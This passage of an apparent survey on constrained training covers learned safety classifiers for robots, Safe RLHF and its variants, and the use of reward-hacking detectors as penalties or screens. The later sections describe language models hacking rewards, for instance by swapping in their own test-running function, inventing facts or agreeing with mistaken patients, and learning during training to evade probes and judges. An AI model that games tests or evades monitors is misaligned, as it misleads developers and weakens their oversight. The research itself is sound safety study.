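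Zhang and colleagues tested the resulting classifier by using it to filter a robot's training data, removing every recorded move it flagged. On five simulated robots, violations were 35% to 97% lower than with an earlier method that also learns from potentially unsafe recordings. In the best case, the number of violating steps in a 1,000-step run fell from 87.5 to 2.8. A hopping robot still averaged 17.6 violating steps per run.

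They also tested navigation in four mazes. With the learned constraint, the robot spent between 4% and 9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for the earlier method. Even with a planner that had the true map, the robot spent up to 6% of its time there because it cut corners while following its route. Some violations therefore come from poor control and would remain with a perfect classifier.

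### Errors in the constraint and in the world model

*Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) tested errors in the constraint separately from errors in the planner's model of the world. The planner draws 1,200 candidate plans and discards those it predicts will break a constraint. It then draws new candidates similar to the best 24 survivors, and repeats this for ten rounds. In one small simulation, a point had to reach a goal without crossing a round obstacle or leaving a square area. The table shows the results of five runs for each setup.

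| Information given to the planner | Closest distance to the goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact constraints | 0.23 | Arrived safely |
| Learned constraints | 0.23 | Arrived safely |
| Learned constraints, trained on half the area | 3.31 | Stayed safe but never arrived |
| Exact constraints plus random noise | 3.94 | Stayed safe but never arrived |
| Exact constraints, but an 80% error in predicted speed | 0.23 | Arrived, with violations in three of five runs |

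The planner became too cautious when the constraint had errors and unsafe when the world model did. When the world model had the wrong speed, the planner checked its predicted path against a perfect constraint, but the point then followed a different path.

Random noise makes the planner cautious because a plan's worst step determines whether it passes. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.35 and is independent at each of a plan's eight steps. A plan that stays 0.35 clear of the obstacle throughout passes only 25% of the time, since one unfavorable error larger than 0.35 is enough to reject it. A plan that spends three steps 0.7 inside the obstacle needs a favorable error of at least 0.7 at all three, which happens about once in 85,000 tries.

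The Road Runner classifier apparently made a different kind of error, erring in the same direction across a whole region of the screen. The agent waited in the corner for many frames. The classifier trained on half the area could have failed in the same way. It had seen no examples from around the goal and happened to treat that region as forbidden, but nothing in its training guaranteed this. Five runs in one environment can't show how often such a classifier would treat an unseen region as allowed instead.

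Roldan Sanchez and colleagues also compared filtering with penalties when the constraints were exact but in conflict. The point was supposed to stay in a lane, but a forbidden disk blocked the lane on the way to the goal. When the filter prioritized avoiding the disk over staying in the lane, the planner reached the goal in all 20 runs, leaving the lane each time and never touching the disk. When both constraints shared a single penalty weight, the planner went through the disk in all 20 runs at every weight they tried from 0.05 to 2. At a weight of 5, it went through the disk in three runs but reached the goal in only two. Using separate weights, with the disk's 25 times as large as the lane's, worked as well as the filter.

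In a harder task, a simulated robot had to push a block along a lane with a forbidden zone. The planners first used exact information, which the researchers then replaced with a learned world model and learned classifiers. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Method | Time in forbidden zone, exact | Time in forbidden zone, learned | Block's final distance from goal, exact | Block's final distance from goal, learned |
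|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both constraints before the task | 0.4% | 0.4% | 21 pixels | 105 pixels |
| Progress first, then the zone, then the lane | 0.5% | 10.4% | 21 pixels | 58 pixels |
| Separate penalty weights, 25 to 1 | 1.2% | 12.0% | 15 pixels | 46 pixels |
| One penalty weight for both | 19.5% | 34.8% | 17 pixels | 22 pixels |

When learned predictions replaced exact information, the strictest method stayed out of the forbidden zone but largely failed at the task. With the single penalty weight, the block stayed close to the goal, but violations nearly doubled. The well-chosen pair of weights did about as well as the ranked filter, whose 10.4% also varied widely between runs. The filter's main advantage was that nobody had to find the weights, and the best weights for this task were not the best for another version of it. Because the researchers replaced the world model and the constraints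 together, it is unclear from the table which replacement caused the added violations.

### Searching more actions at each step

Some robots learn only from recordings, without practice of their own. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of making such robots respect a cost limit. Nine of the tasks came from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym, in which simulated robots must avoid hazards or stay below a speed limit. In the table, a cost of 1 is exactly at the limit, and returns of 0 and 1 are those of the worst and best runs in the recordings.

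| Method | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all the recordings | 0.49 | 7.67 |
| Penalizing unsafe or unfamiliar actions | 0.05 | 11.51 |
| Cost limit with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.52 | 12.58 |
| Earlier method that judges safety state by state | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Keswani and colleagues' method | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The Lagrangian method did worse than plain imitation. Its costs ranged from zero on one task to 57 times the limit on another. A likely reason is that the method can only limit an estimate of the cost, and nothing in the recordings corrects an estimate that is too low. An agent that practices in a simulator can measure its real cost, so this result is weak evidence about cost limits in that setting.

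The two methods with low costs estimate whether the agent can still continue safely from each state. Keswani and colleagues' version applies constrained best-of-N at every step. The policy proposes N actions, a learned hazard score filters them, and predicted reward ranks those that pass. If none passes, the robot takes the action with the lowest hazard score.

The researchers varied N on five tasks, two from Safety-Gymnasium and three from another collection.

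| Task | Return, N = 1 | Return, N = 16 | Return, N = 64 | Cost, N = 1 | Cost, N = 16 | Cost, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Walker2d | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| AntRun | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BallCircle | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BallRun | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More candidates didn't raise the cost on any task. A larger set is more likely to contain an action that passes the filter, so the robot uses its fallback less often. However, the return fell slightly on all five tasks between 16 and 64 candidates, as one would expect if the search had begun to exploit errors in the predicted reward, which serves as the objective. For Walker2d, Keswani and colleagues suggest instead that a larger set can favor less hazardous actions at the expense of return.

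On three other tasks, the filter passed between 12.5% and 25.7% of the steps that preceded a violation. Those figures may overstate the filter's errors, because a step counted as unsafe if a violation followed at any later point in the run, even if a later action caused it. They also come from tests with 16 candidates, so they don't show whether a wider search would find more unsafe candidates that the filter passes. Even a search over 64 candidates is small compared with the 8,192 in Wachi and colleagues' toy problem.

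A filter that fails with one source of proposed actions can be adequate with another. On one driving task, Keswani and colleagues kept the same filter and 16 candidate actions but changed how widely the policy sampled. Three fixed sampling widths gave costs of 1.36 to 1.63, all over the limit. Sampling more narrowly near danger and more widely elsewhere lowered the cost to 0.80, with almost the same return.

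The researchers also retrained their system on only the 20% of recordings with the lowest cost, which left fewer examples of violations. The cost stayed at zero on all three tasks they tried, but Hopper's return dropped from 0.83 to 0.27 and a four-legged robot's from 0.81 to 0.46. Gaps in the data made the robots more cautious, as they had the planner whose classifier was trained on data from half the area. The robots also had less opportunity to exploit gaps than the Road Runner agent, because their training kept them close to recorded behavior and gave them no practice against the filter.

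### Harder constraints and stronger agents

The forbidden states in these experiments are mostly simple, such as a strip of the screen, a disk or everything beyond a line. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment, for instance by moving its paddle up. Losing a point in Pong would have been harder to prevent, because the mistake that causes it can come hundreds of frames earlier. To block that mistake, a classifier would have to predict the rest of the rally.

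Rare catastrophes also make a classifier expensive to train. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once every 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where agents explore slowly, they estimate at least a year. They suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, which would supply more examples per hour.

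The agents were weak too. The one in Road Runner needed 16 million frames to find its trick at random. An agent that could work out what the classifier had learned might need far fewer attempts, so we can't use that figure to estimate how long a gate would hold against a more capable system.

Even counting violations is harder on real robots. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a camera may show an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain. A failed attempt can also damage the object or leave the robot unable to continue, so developers can't let a physical robot cause 10,000 accidents to find out which ones its classifier misses.

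## Fine-tuning language models under a learned cost limit

A chatbot can give thousands of harmful answers in a laboratory without hurting anyone. Developers can therefore collect its mistakes, pay people to label them, train a model of harm on the labels, and fine-tune the chatbot against that model. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) did this with a cost limit, and much of the later work on language models builds on this method.

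### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Dai and colleagues asked workers to judge the helpfulness and harmlessness of answers separately. Giving a single overall preference requires a person to decide how much each quality counts. For example, when a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Workers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Workers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

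The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model, and the harm comparisons train a cost model that scores the more harmful answer higher. Comparisons alone don't fix a zero point, so Dai and colleagues imagine an answer on the border between harmful and harmless, with a cost of zero, and treat each safety label as a comparison with that answer. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a cost of 2 then means an 88% chance that the answer is harmful, and a cost of −2 means a 12% chance, so answers with a positive cost are classified as harmful and those with a negative cost as harmless.

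Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to achieve with neural networks because the condition covers every possible response. Dai and colleagues therefore limit the average cost and use a Lagrange multiplier to set its weight during training.

### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, and ran the procedure three times. In each round, the current chatbot wrote three to six answers per prompt, workers labelled them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before fine-tuning the chatbot. From the second round on, the researchers also attacked the chatbot and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses.

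Workers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Because people made these judgments, the improvement was more than a better score from the cost model. Human raters also found the final model more helpful.

The result doesn't show how long a single cost model would stay reliable, because each round used a new one. If the language model had learned to give harmful answers that the old cost model missed, similar answers could appear in the next round's data and receive correct labels. The cost models still made many mistakes, classifying 96% of test answers correctly in the first round but only 85% and 86% in the next two, after the attacks had added harder prompts.

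Dai and colleagues also compared the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty on cost, using seven weights from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 compared the resulting models' answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but fell short of Safe RLHF. Every run trained against the learned cost, so the experiment compares ways of setting the weight and doesn't test whether a limit makes the cost model's errors harder to exploit.

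### Holding reward scores at a useful level

Safe RLHF limits the harm score but still maximizes a learned helpfulness score, which can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving. Moskovitz and colleagues instead turned the reward scores into constraints. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset, using two reward scores. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches the next reply in the transcript. The other score comes from a learned classifier and measures whether the model's reply has the same intent as the one in the transcript, such as asking a question or giving information.

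The researchers used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity as the ground truth. When they trained GPT-2 on either score alone, this average rose and then fell. They call the score at which the average peaked the proxy point. Because the two scores affect each other, the researchers fitted a surface to the results and set both targets at its highest point. These joint targets worked better than targets set at the two separate peaks.

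They then compared several ways of training with those targets:

| Name | What training maximizes | Condition on each score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum of the scores, while staying close to the original model | None |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness of the scores to their targets, with fixed weights | None |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the scores | At or below its target |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | At or above its target |
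| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | Equal to its target |

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO did best on the measure of truth, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. Under μ-PPO, the intent score kept rising past its target. ξ-PPO prevents this by letting a multiplier become negative, so that training lowers a score that is too high. All-PPO did worse than both, probably because maximizing and capping the same scores made training unstable. When training ran three times as long as planned, ξ-PPO also held up better than PPO with its fixed weights.

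Once both scores reach their targets, the two successful methods train the model only to stay close to the original, so exploiting errors in either score brings no further reward. In Wachi and colleagues' experiments with filters, by contrast, the reward model's ranking amplified the filter's errors.

All these methods need to measure the true quality of the model's answers to find the targets. Setting the targets 10% too low made the model improve faster at first but level off sooner, and setting them 10% too high let it optimize the scores past the point where they were useful. In this experiment, a computer could calculate the true quality with very little computation. For a real chatbot, developers would have to pause training and ask people to judge the answers.

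Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the training needed by adjusting the targets during a single run. The program trained the model to reach one pair of targets, measured the true quality and used the result to choose the next pair. This worked well, but the range of achievable targets was small, so the search may have started close to a good pair.

### When harmless answers offset harmful ones

A limit on average cost permits very harmful answers as long as other answers score low enough. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In the paper's example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, even though a cost of 5 means a 99% chance of harm.

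Measuring cost as the log-odds of harm makes the problem worse. Log-odds have no lower bound, so lowering the cost of an answer that is already almost certainly harmless can offset more harm elsewhere. If the first answer's cost dropped from −10 to −20, its chance of harm would barely change, but the second answer's cost could rise to 20 without breaking the limit. Limiting the average probability of harm, which is about 50% in the original example, would reduce this effect.

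Peng and colleagues replace each cost C with the larger of C and zero. Costs of −10 and −1 then both count as zero, and neither can offset a harmful answer. Training scores an answer on helpfulness alone if its cost is zero or less. Otherwise, it subtracts the cost multiplied by a weight that grows with each violation. If the weight could grow without limit, this would be equivalent to requiring a cost of zero or less for every answer. In practice, the researchers cap the weight, so a large enough gain in helpfulness can still outweigh a violation.

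*Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies a similar idea to supervised fine-tuning. It sets a limit for each training example and lets an example exceed its limit with a penalty.

Peng and colleagues tested their method, RePO, on two models. They rated one set of answers with the cost model used in training, and used GPT-4 as an independent judge of answers to a mostly different set of prompts.

| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe, according to the training cost model | Safe, according to GPT-4 |
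|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Supervised only | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

After Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was far below zero, but 23% of its answers had costs above zero. Both judges rated more of RePO's answers as safe.

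For Alpaca-7B, the gap between the judges was 20 percentage points before training and 39 after Safe RLHF. A wider gap is expected if training partly exploited the cost model's errors, although the difference in prompts could also have contributed. The gap was smaller with RePO, at 24 points, but some of that difference is inevitable when nearly all answers pass.

An average limit may also fail to make a model safer if the model already meets it. Peng and colleagues started one run with a model whose average cost was below the limit even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit didn't make it safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

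Safe RLHF can make a model that is already fairly safe less safe. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Llama3-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to refuse harmful requests. The share of successful attacks on the HarmBench benchmark rose from 7.5% to 41.3%. One possible reason is that the average cost was already below the limit. The multiplier would then have fallen to zero, and the model would have been trained only on the reward for helpfulness.

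### A confidence test for the average

A model can seem to meet its limit by luck, because developers estimate the average cost from a limited number of answers. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF, which has three steps:

1. Set aside some prompts for a final test.
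2. Train on the others under a stricter limit, which adds a safety margin to the measured average cost.
3. Accept the model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost, measured on the reserved prompts, is within the original limit.

The bound in the third step is

average cost + t × s / √m

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of reserved prompts, and t depends on the required confidence. With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and 90% confidence, the margin is about 0.2. If the model fails the test, the method returns no model. The chance of accepting a model whose true average cost is over the limit is then at most 10%, provided that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

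In 30 runs with a small model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would happen about 4% of the time. The researchers also tried stricter limits, with one run for each. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. The researchers measured all these results with the same cost model they used in training. In an independent comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's 46 times and more harmful 29 times.

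The guarantee covers only sampling error. Harmless answers can still offset harmful ones, and a missed violation still counts as a low cost. The zero point is also less meaningful than in Safe RLHF, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons without the additional safety labels. Adding 5 to every cost would fit those comparisons equally well, but a model that had passed the test could then fail it.

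### Giving more weight to the worst answers

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead considers the whole range of costs. It ranks a model's answers from least to most costly and compares them with the starting model's answers at the same ranks. Ideally, the new model's cost would be no higher at any rank, a condition known as first-order stochastic dominance. The paper's method, RAD, trains toward this by requiring the improvements, averaged over all ranks, to reach a set amount.

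This requirement doesn't count ranks where the cost rises. Suppose the starting model gives four equally likely answers with costs of −6, −2, 2 and 6, and the new model's costs are −26, −22, −18 and 12. Three ranks improve by 20 each and the fourth counts as zero, so the average improvement is 15. That satisfies a required improvement of 10, although the worst answer's cost has doubled. With equal weight on all ranks, the requirement is looser than a limit on the average cost, which would count the increase. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee of lower risk requires such increases to vanish, and report that the increases usually come close to zero by the end of training.

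Putting more weight on the worst ranks solves the problem in this example. If only the worst quarter counted, the new model would fail because it made no improvement there. Chittepu and colleagues tested several weightings on a 3-billion-parameter model. They used the cost model from training to measure the share of safe answers. As an independent check, they had GPT-4o-mini compare answers with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, whose prompts were not used in training. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three runs.

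| Training | Safe, according to the training cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, only the worst answers | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| RAD, exponentially rising weights | 96% | 28% | 20% |
| RAD, weights rising as a power of rank | 96% | 30% | 21% |

Equal weights brought no clear benefit, as expected from the looser requirement. The version that counted only the worst answers did best when the training cost model scored the answers, but its four-point lead under the independent judge was small compared with the variation between runs. The two versions with steadily rising weights had clearer leads of eight and ten points. Focusing the limit on the worst answers therefore seems to help, but the cost model determines which answers count as worst, so a harmful answer that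 it scores as harmless gets little weight.

### A penalty and a limit on the same signal

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), a sampling method by Chittepu and colleagues, applies the cost limit when the model answers instead of during training. It ranks sampled answers by reward minus a weighted cost. Raising the weight never raises the average cost of the ideal policy behind the method, so a simple search can find the right weight.

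This works because the method includes a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. In the earlier example with three actions, no fixed weight led the agent to the best mixture, because its choice jumped from one action to another as the weight changed. With a KL penalty, the probabilities change smoothly. If the starting policy chooses A, B and C equally often and the KL penalty has strength 1, then at a weight of about 16.55 the agent chooses A 56% of the time, B 41% and C 3%. The average harm score is then 0.1, which is the limit, and the average reward is 6.44, close to the best possible 6.5.

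When training includes a KL penalty, a fixed penalty on cost can thus lead to the same policy as a limit on average cost, with the same incentive to exploit the cost model's errors. The advantage of the limit is that training finds the weight automatically. In theory, each fixed weight that Dai and colleagues tried should have given the best policy for some limit. The fixed weights probably did worse because of the way training proceeded, or because GPT-4's judgments differed from the learned scores.

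In Chittepu and colleagues' tests on 1,024 prompts, Safe RLHF still balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than LARA. Scores from separate learned reward and cost models and from GPT-4o-mini both showed this, so the advantage of retraining didn't depend on the cost model used in training. LARA's weight also depends on the prompts used to choose it, so the average cost may exceed the limit if users' prompts are different.

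*IR3* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) directly compares penalizing a learned measure of reward hacking with limiting it. Reward hacking is behavior that earns a high reward without being good. To build the measure, the method compares a fine-tuned language model's answers with those of its predecessor and reconstructs a reward that would explain the difference. It then breaks this reward into features, such as padding or stock refusal phrases, and flags those that contribute unusually strongly to the reward in known examples of hacking. This divides the reward into a clean part and a hacking part.

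They tried four ways of suppressing the hacking part:

- Removal trains the model on the clean part alone.
- The penalty subtracts a fixed multiple of the hacking part from the clean part.
- The limit maximizes the clean part while holding the average hacking part to a set level, typically 10% to 20% of the original.
- Imitation samples several answers, picks the one with the best penalized reward, and trains the model to copy it if its hacking part is small enough.

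The table covers three separate tests. In the first, a known reward model served as the ground truth. The second measured how often answers beat those of comparison models at the same length, and the third measured refusals of harmless requests.

| Method | True reward | Wins at equal length | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 3.52 | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Removal | 4.21 | 63.5% | 10.8% |
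| Penalty | 4.38 | 67.2% | 8.2% |
| Limit | 4.35 | 68.5% | 8.8% |
| Imitation | 4.12 | 71.8% | 11.5% |

None of these measures is the hacking signal itself. The penalty and the limit performed almost equally, with the penalty slightly ahead on two measures and the limit on one. This would follow from LARA's mathematics if the multiplier settled near the penalty weight the researchers had chosen. Both did better than removal on all three measures, so discouraging the flagged features worked better than just not rewarding them.

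The signal depends on examples of hacking that people have already collected, typically 100 to 500 of them, and it may miss kinds of hacking that nobody has seen. Beigi and colleagues compared models at the end of training, so the near tie doesn't show whether the penalty or the limit would fail first if training continued and the model began to find hacks that the signal misses.

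## Detectors of reward hacking used as a penalty or as a screen

A model can learn a detector's errors from training only if the detector's verdicts affect that training. Developers could therefore keep the detector out of training and use it once, to accept or reject the finished model. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025), Matt MacDermott argues that developers learn much more from a detector when they use it this way. Misalignment here means that a model's goals differ from the ones its developers intended.

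### Accepting or rejecting finished models

MacDermott compares two people looking for a French speaker. One asks passers-by to translate a phrase, and the first who can does speak French. The other, Bob, puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 to the first person who comes to the next street corner and says "I want a million pounds" in French. The first passer-by gets the translation from ChatGPT and takes the money, but is no more likely to speak French than anyone else on the street. Translating the phrase was good evidence of speaking French until people had a reason to prepare for the test.

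Suppose that 10% of training runs produce an aligned model, and that the detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If developers instead train every model to pass, and the training changes nothing else about the models, the chance stays at 10%. MacDermott accepts that real detectors may be worse and aligned models rarer. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance to about 2%.

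A published reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* (2025), argues that neither approach is always better. It uses Bayes' rule:

odds that a passing model is aligned = (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models) × odds that any model is aligned

Training against the detector makes passing it weaker evidence of alignment, but it may also produce more aligned models, especially if it starts while the model is too weak to fool the detector. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, developers would do better than the 50% they get by only rejecting models that fail, even if the detector then passed every model.

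The reply also points out that rejecting models is expensive. In the example, 18% of models pass, so developers need about 5.6 runs on average to get one that does. At the reply's figure of $10 billion a run, that comes to about $56 billion. Developers who can afford only one run have an 82% chance of getting a model that fails. For them, the quality of the first model matters more than how well the detector works.

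Repeated rejection also selects for misaligned models that the detector misses. With a single run, the developers have a 9% chance of accepting a misaligned model. If they allow up to ten runs and stop at the first model that passes, the chance is 43%.

That calculation treats the runs as independent, but the same people usually design all of them, so each failure is also evidence that their method doesn't work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the method produces aligned models 20% of the time and a 50% chance that it never does. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first try still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the eleventh has only a 19% chance of being aligned, because the method probably never works and the detector has probably missed a misaligned model.

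### Penalizing hacks or leaving them out

Developers can also reject individual answers during training. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compares two ways of doing this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The first penalizes answers that a detector flags as reward hacking. The second, screening, leaves flagged answers out of the training update, so the update neither encourages nor discourages them.

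The model solved programming problems and earned 3 points for passing the tests, plus 0.5 for correctly formatted code. It could exploit a loophole by including its own version of the function that ran the tests, which then replaced the real one. An answer counted as a hack if it passed only the model's own tests. Before training, the model hacked or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. Without a detector, it found the loophole in every run, within about 100 training steps. By the end of training, it hacked in 79% of its answers to new problems. In another 14%, it replaced the tests but also solved the problem.

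The training algorithm draws 16 answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose ten of the 16 answers are wrong, two are correct and four are hacks. The table shows how far each answer's reward is from the average when the penalty equals the 3 points an answer earns for passing the tests.

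| Use of a perfect detector | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.1 | +1.9 | +1.9 |
| Penalty | −0.4 | +2.6 | −0.4 |
| Screening | −0.5 | +2.5 | No effect |

With a perfect detector, the penalty kept hacking at about 0%, while screening let it rise to 0.9%. The models trained with these methods both solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, so preventing hacks doesn't have to reduce what a model learns.

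Hacking increases under screening even though no hack enters an update. The researchers attribute this to correct answers that also replaced the tests. These answers weren't hacks, so the detector didn't flag them, and training on them made replacing the tests more common. In the example, one such answer pushes the model toward replacing the tests by 2.5 under screening. Under the penalty, it pushes by 2.6, but the four hacks together push in the opposite direction by 1.5.

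The researchers then randomly flipped some of the detector's verdicts, lowering its accuracy to 90% or 70%. The penalty still prevented hacking better than screening did, but it also reduced learning more because it punished harmless answers.

In one run with the 90% detector, the penalty failed because it was too small. A hack had a 90% chance of earning 0.5 and a 10% chance of earning 3.5, for an average of 0.8. An honest wrong answer earned 0.5, so hacking still earned more on average when the model couldn't solve the problem. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average for hacking to −0.1, but it would also have punished false alarms more heavily.

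Screening has no such setting to adjust. Only the hacks the detector misses enter an update, and each receives the full reward of 3.5. A better detector misses fewer hacks but does not reduce the reward for those it misses. If the detector also flags many harmless answers, the few missed hacks make up a larger share of the answers that remain. In some runs this was enough for hacking to become dominant within a few steps.

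The researchers also tested two realistic detectors. The first was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It was only 80% accurate, but it prevented hacking in all three runs when used as a penalty. As a screen, it failed in one run of three. The second was a language model acting as a judge. It was only about 50% accurate during training, but it caught 85% to 95% of hacks and gave some protection as a penalty. As a screen, it failed in two runs of three.

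Across five detectors, with three runs per detector for each method, hacking rose above 20% in four of the 15 screened runs and one of the 15 penalized runs. If those five runs were spread at random among the 30, at least four would be screened runs about 16% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that screening allows more hacking. Screening did reduce learning slightly less than the penalty did. At the same detector accuracy, screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3).

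### Habits that spread without being rewarded

The spread of test replacement under a perfect screen is an example of a more general effect. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that one can read off the answer itself,

change in the trait's average level = covariance of w and s

Here w is the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability, and s measures how strongly the answer shows the trait. If 20% of answers replace the tests and an update makes those answers 1.5 times as likely on average, their share rises by 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percentage points. The trait spreads if it is more common among the answers that training makes more likely, whether or not the reward was meant to encourage it.

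Soubki and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and the model earned a reward only for correct answers. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every suggestion in a test where all of them were wrong.

Removing every hack from the training data can fail to prevent reward hacking, even when training uses no rewards. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with one incorrect test case and told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases for them. They kept only the honest solutions, inspected these by hand as well, and fine-tuned the model on them without the instruction. The fine-tuned model hacked more often than the original on problems of the same kind. When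 they kept the instruction during fine-tuning, hacking fell.

Half the training examples mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on this reasoning encouraged hacking, even though every solution was honest. They found the effect in one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they say it is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. Two models that hacked often before training on the same data hacked less afterward. A screen that checks only final answers can therefore miss reasoning that encourages hacking, but how much this matters depends on how often the model already hacks.

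### Stronger signals and more evasion

The 2025 experiments used three runs of 200 steps for each setup. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used ten runs of 400 steps on the same kind of coding task, and the results were worse. With perfect screening, hacks eventually outnumbered correct answers in four of the ten runs.

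Penalties based on realistic detectors also did badly. Most runs ended in hacking with either the new probe, which was trained on examples of other kinds of deception, or the judge, a larger Qwen model. Simulated detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, with random errors, did as well as or better than real detectors of equal or higher accuracy.

Two detectors can be equally accurate but differ in how easily a model can exploit their errors. Random errors follow no pattern, so a model can't learn to cause them. But a real detector tends to make the same errors on similar answers, and training can make those answers more common. Accuracy measured before training is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work as a penalty.

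In the first three runs with the judge as a penalty, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. This is a problem for developers who train against one detector and keep another for the final test, because the second may share many of the first one's errors.

Wong and colleagues also varied how much the detector contributed to the reward by changing the size of the penalty, moving the detector's threshold, and comparing a fixed penalty with one that rose with the detector's score. Runs ended in hacking less often when the penalties contributed more early in training, with a correlation of −0.65. Larger contributions also went with more evasion of the probe, measured by how far training had lowered its scores, but this correlation was weaker, at 0.24.

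At the strongest setting, where the penalty rose with the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs collapsed into worthless answers that the probe didn't flag. A low probe score had become the main objective, and training favored it even when the answers had no other benefit, as with action D in the earlier example.

Screening with the probe produced no measurable evasion. Hacking still occurred, but through errors the probe already had before training. When judges were the detectors, screening worked no better than a penalty.

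A penalty can also badly weaken a detector while appearing to prevent hacking. In one run with a low threshold, the model never hacked, but training still lowered the probe's scores. When the researchers tested the probe on hacks from other runs, it caught 48% of them, down from 89%. Developers who checked only the model's answers would have considered the run a success, even though they would have been less able to detect later hacks.

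### Improved detectors in two other settings

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks. In medical chat, the model received 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and half a point for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient's suggestion. The hack was to go along with mistaken patients. In the other task, writing short biographies, the reward gave double weight to the number of facts, and the model learned to make facts up.

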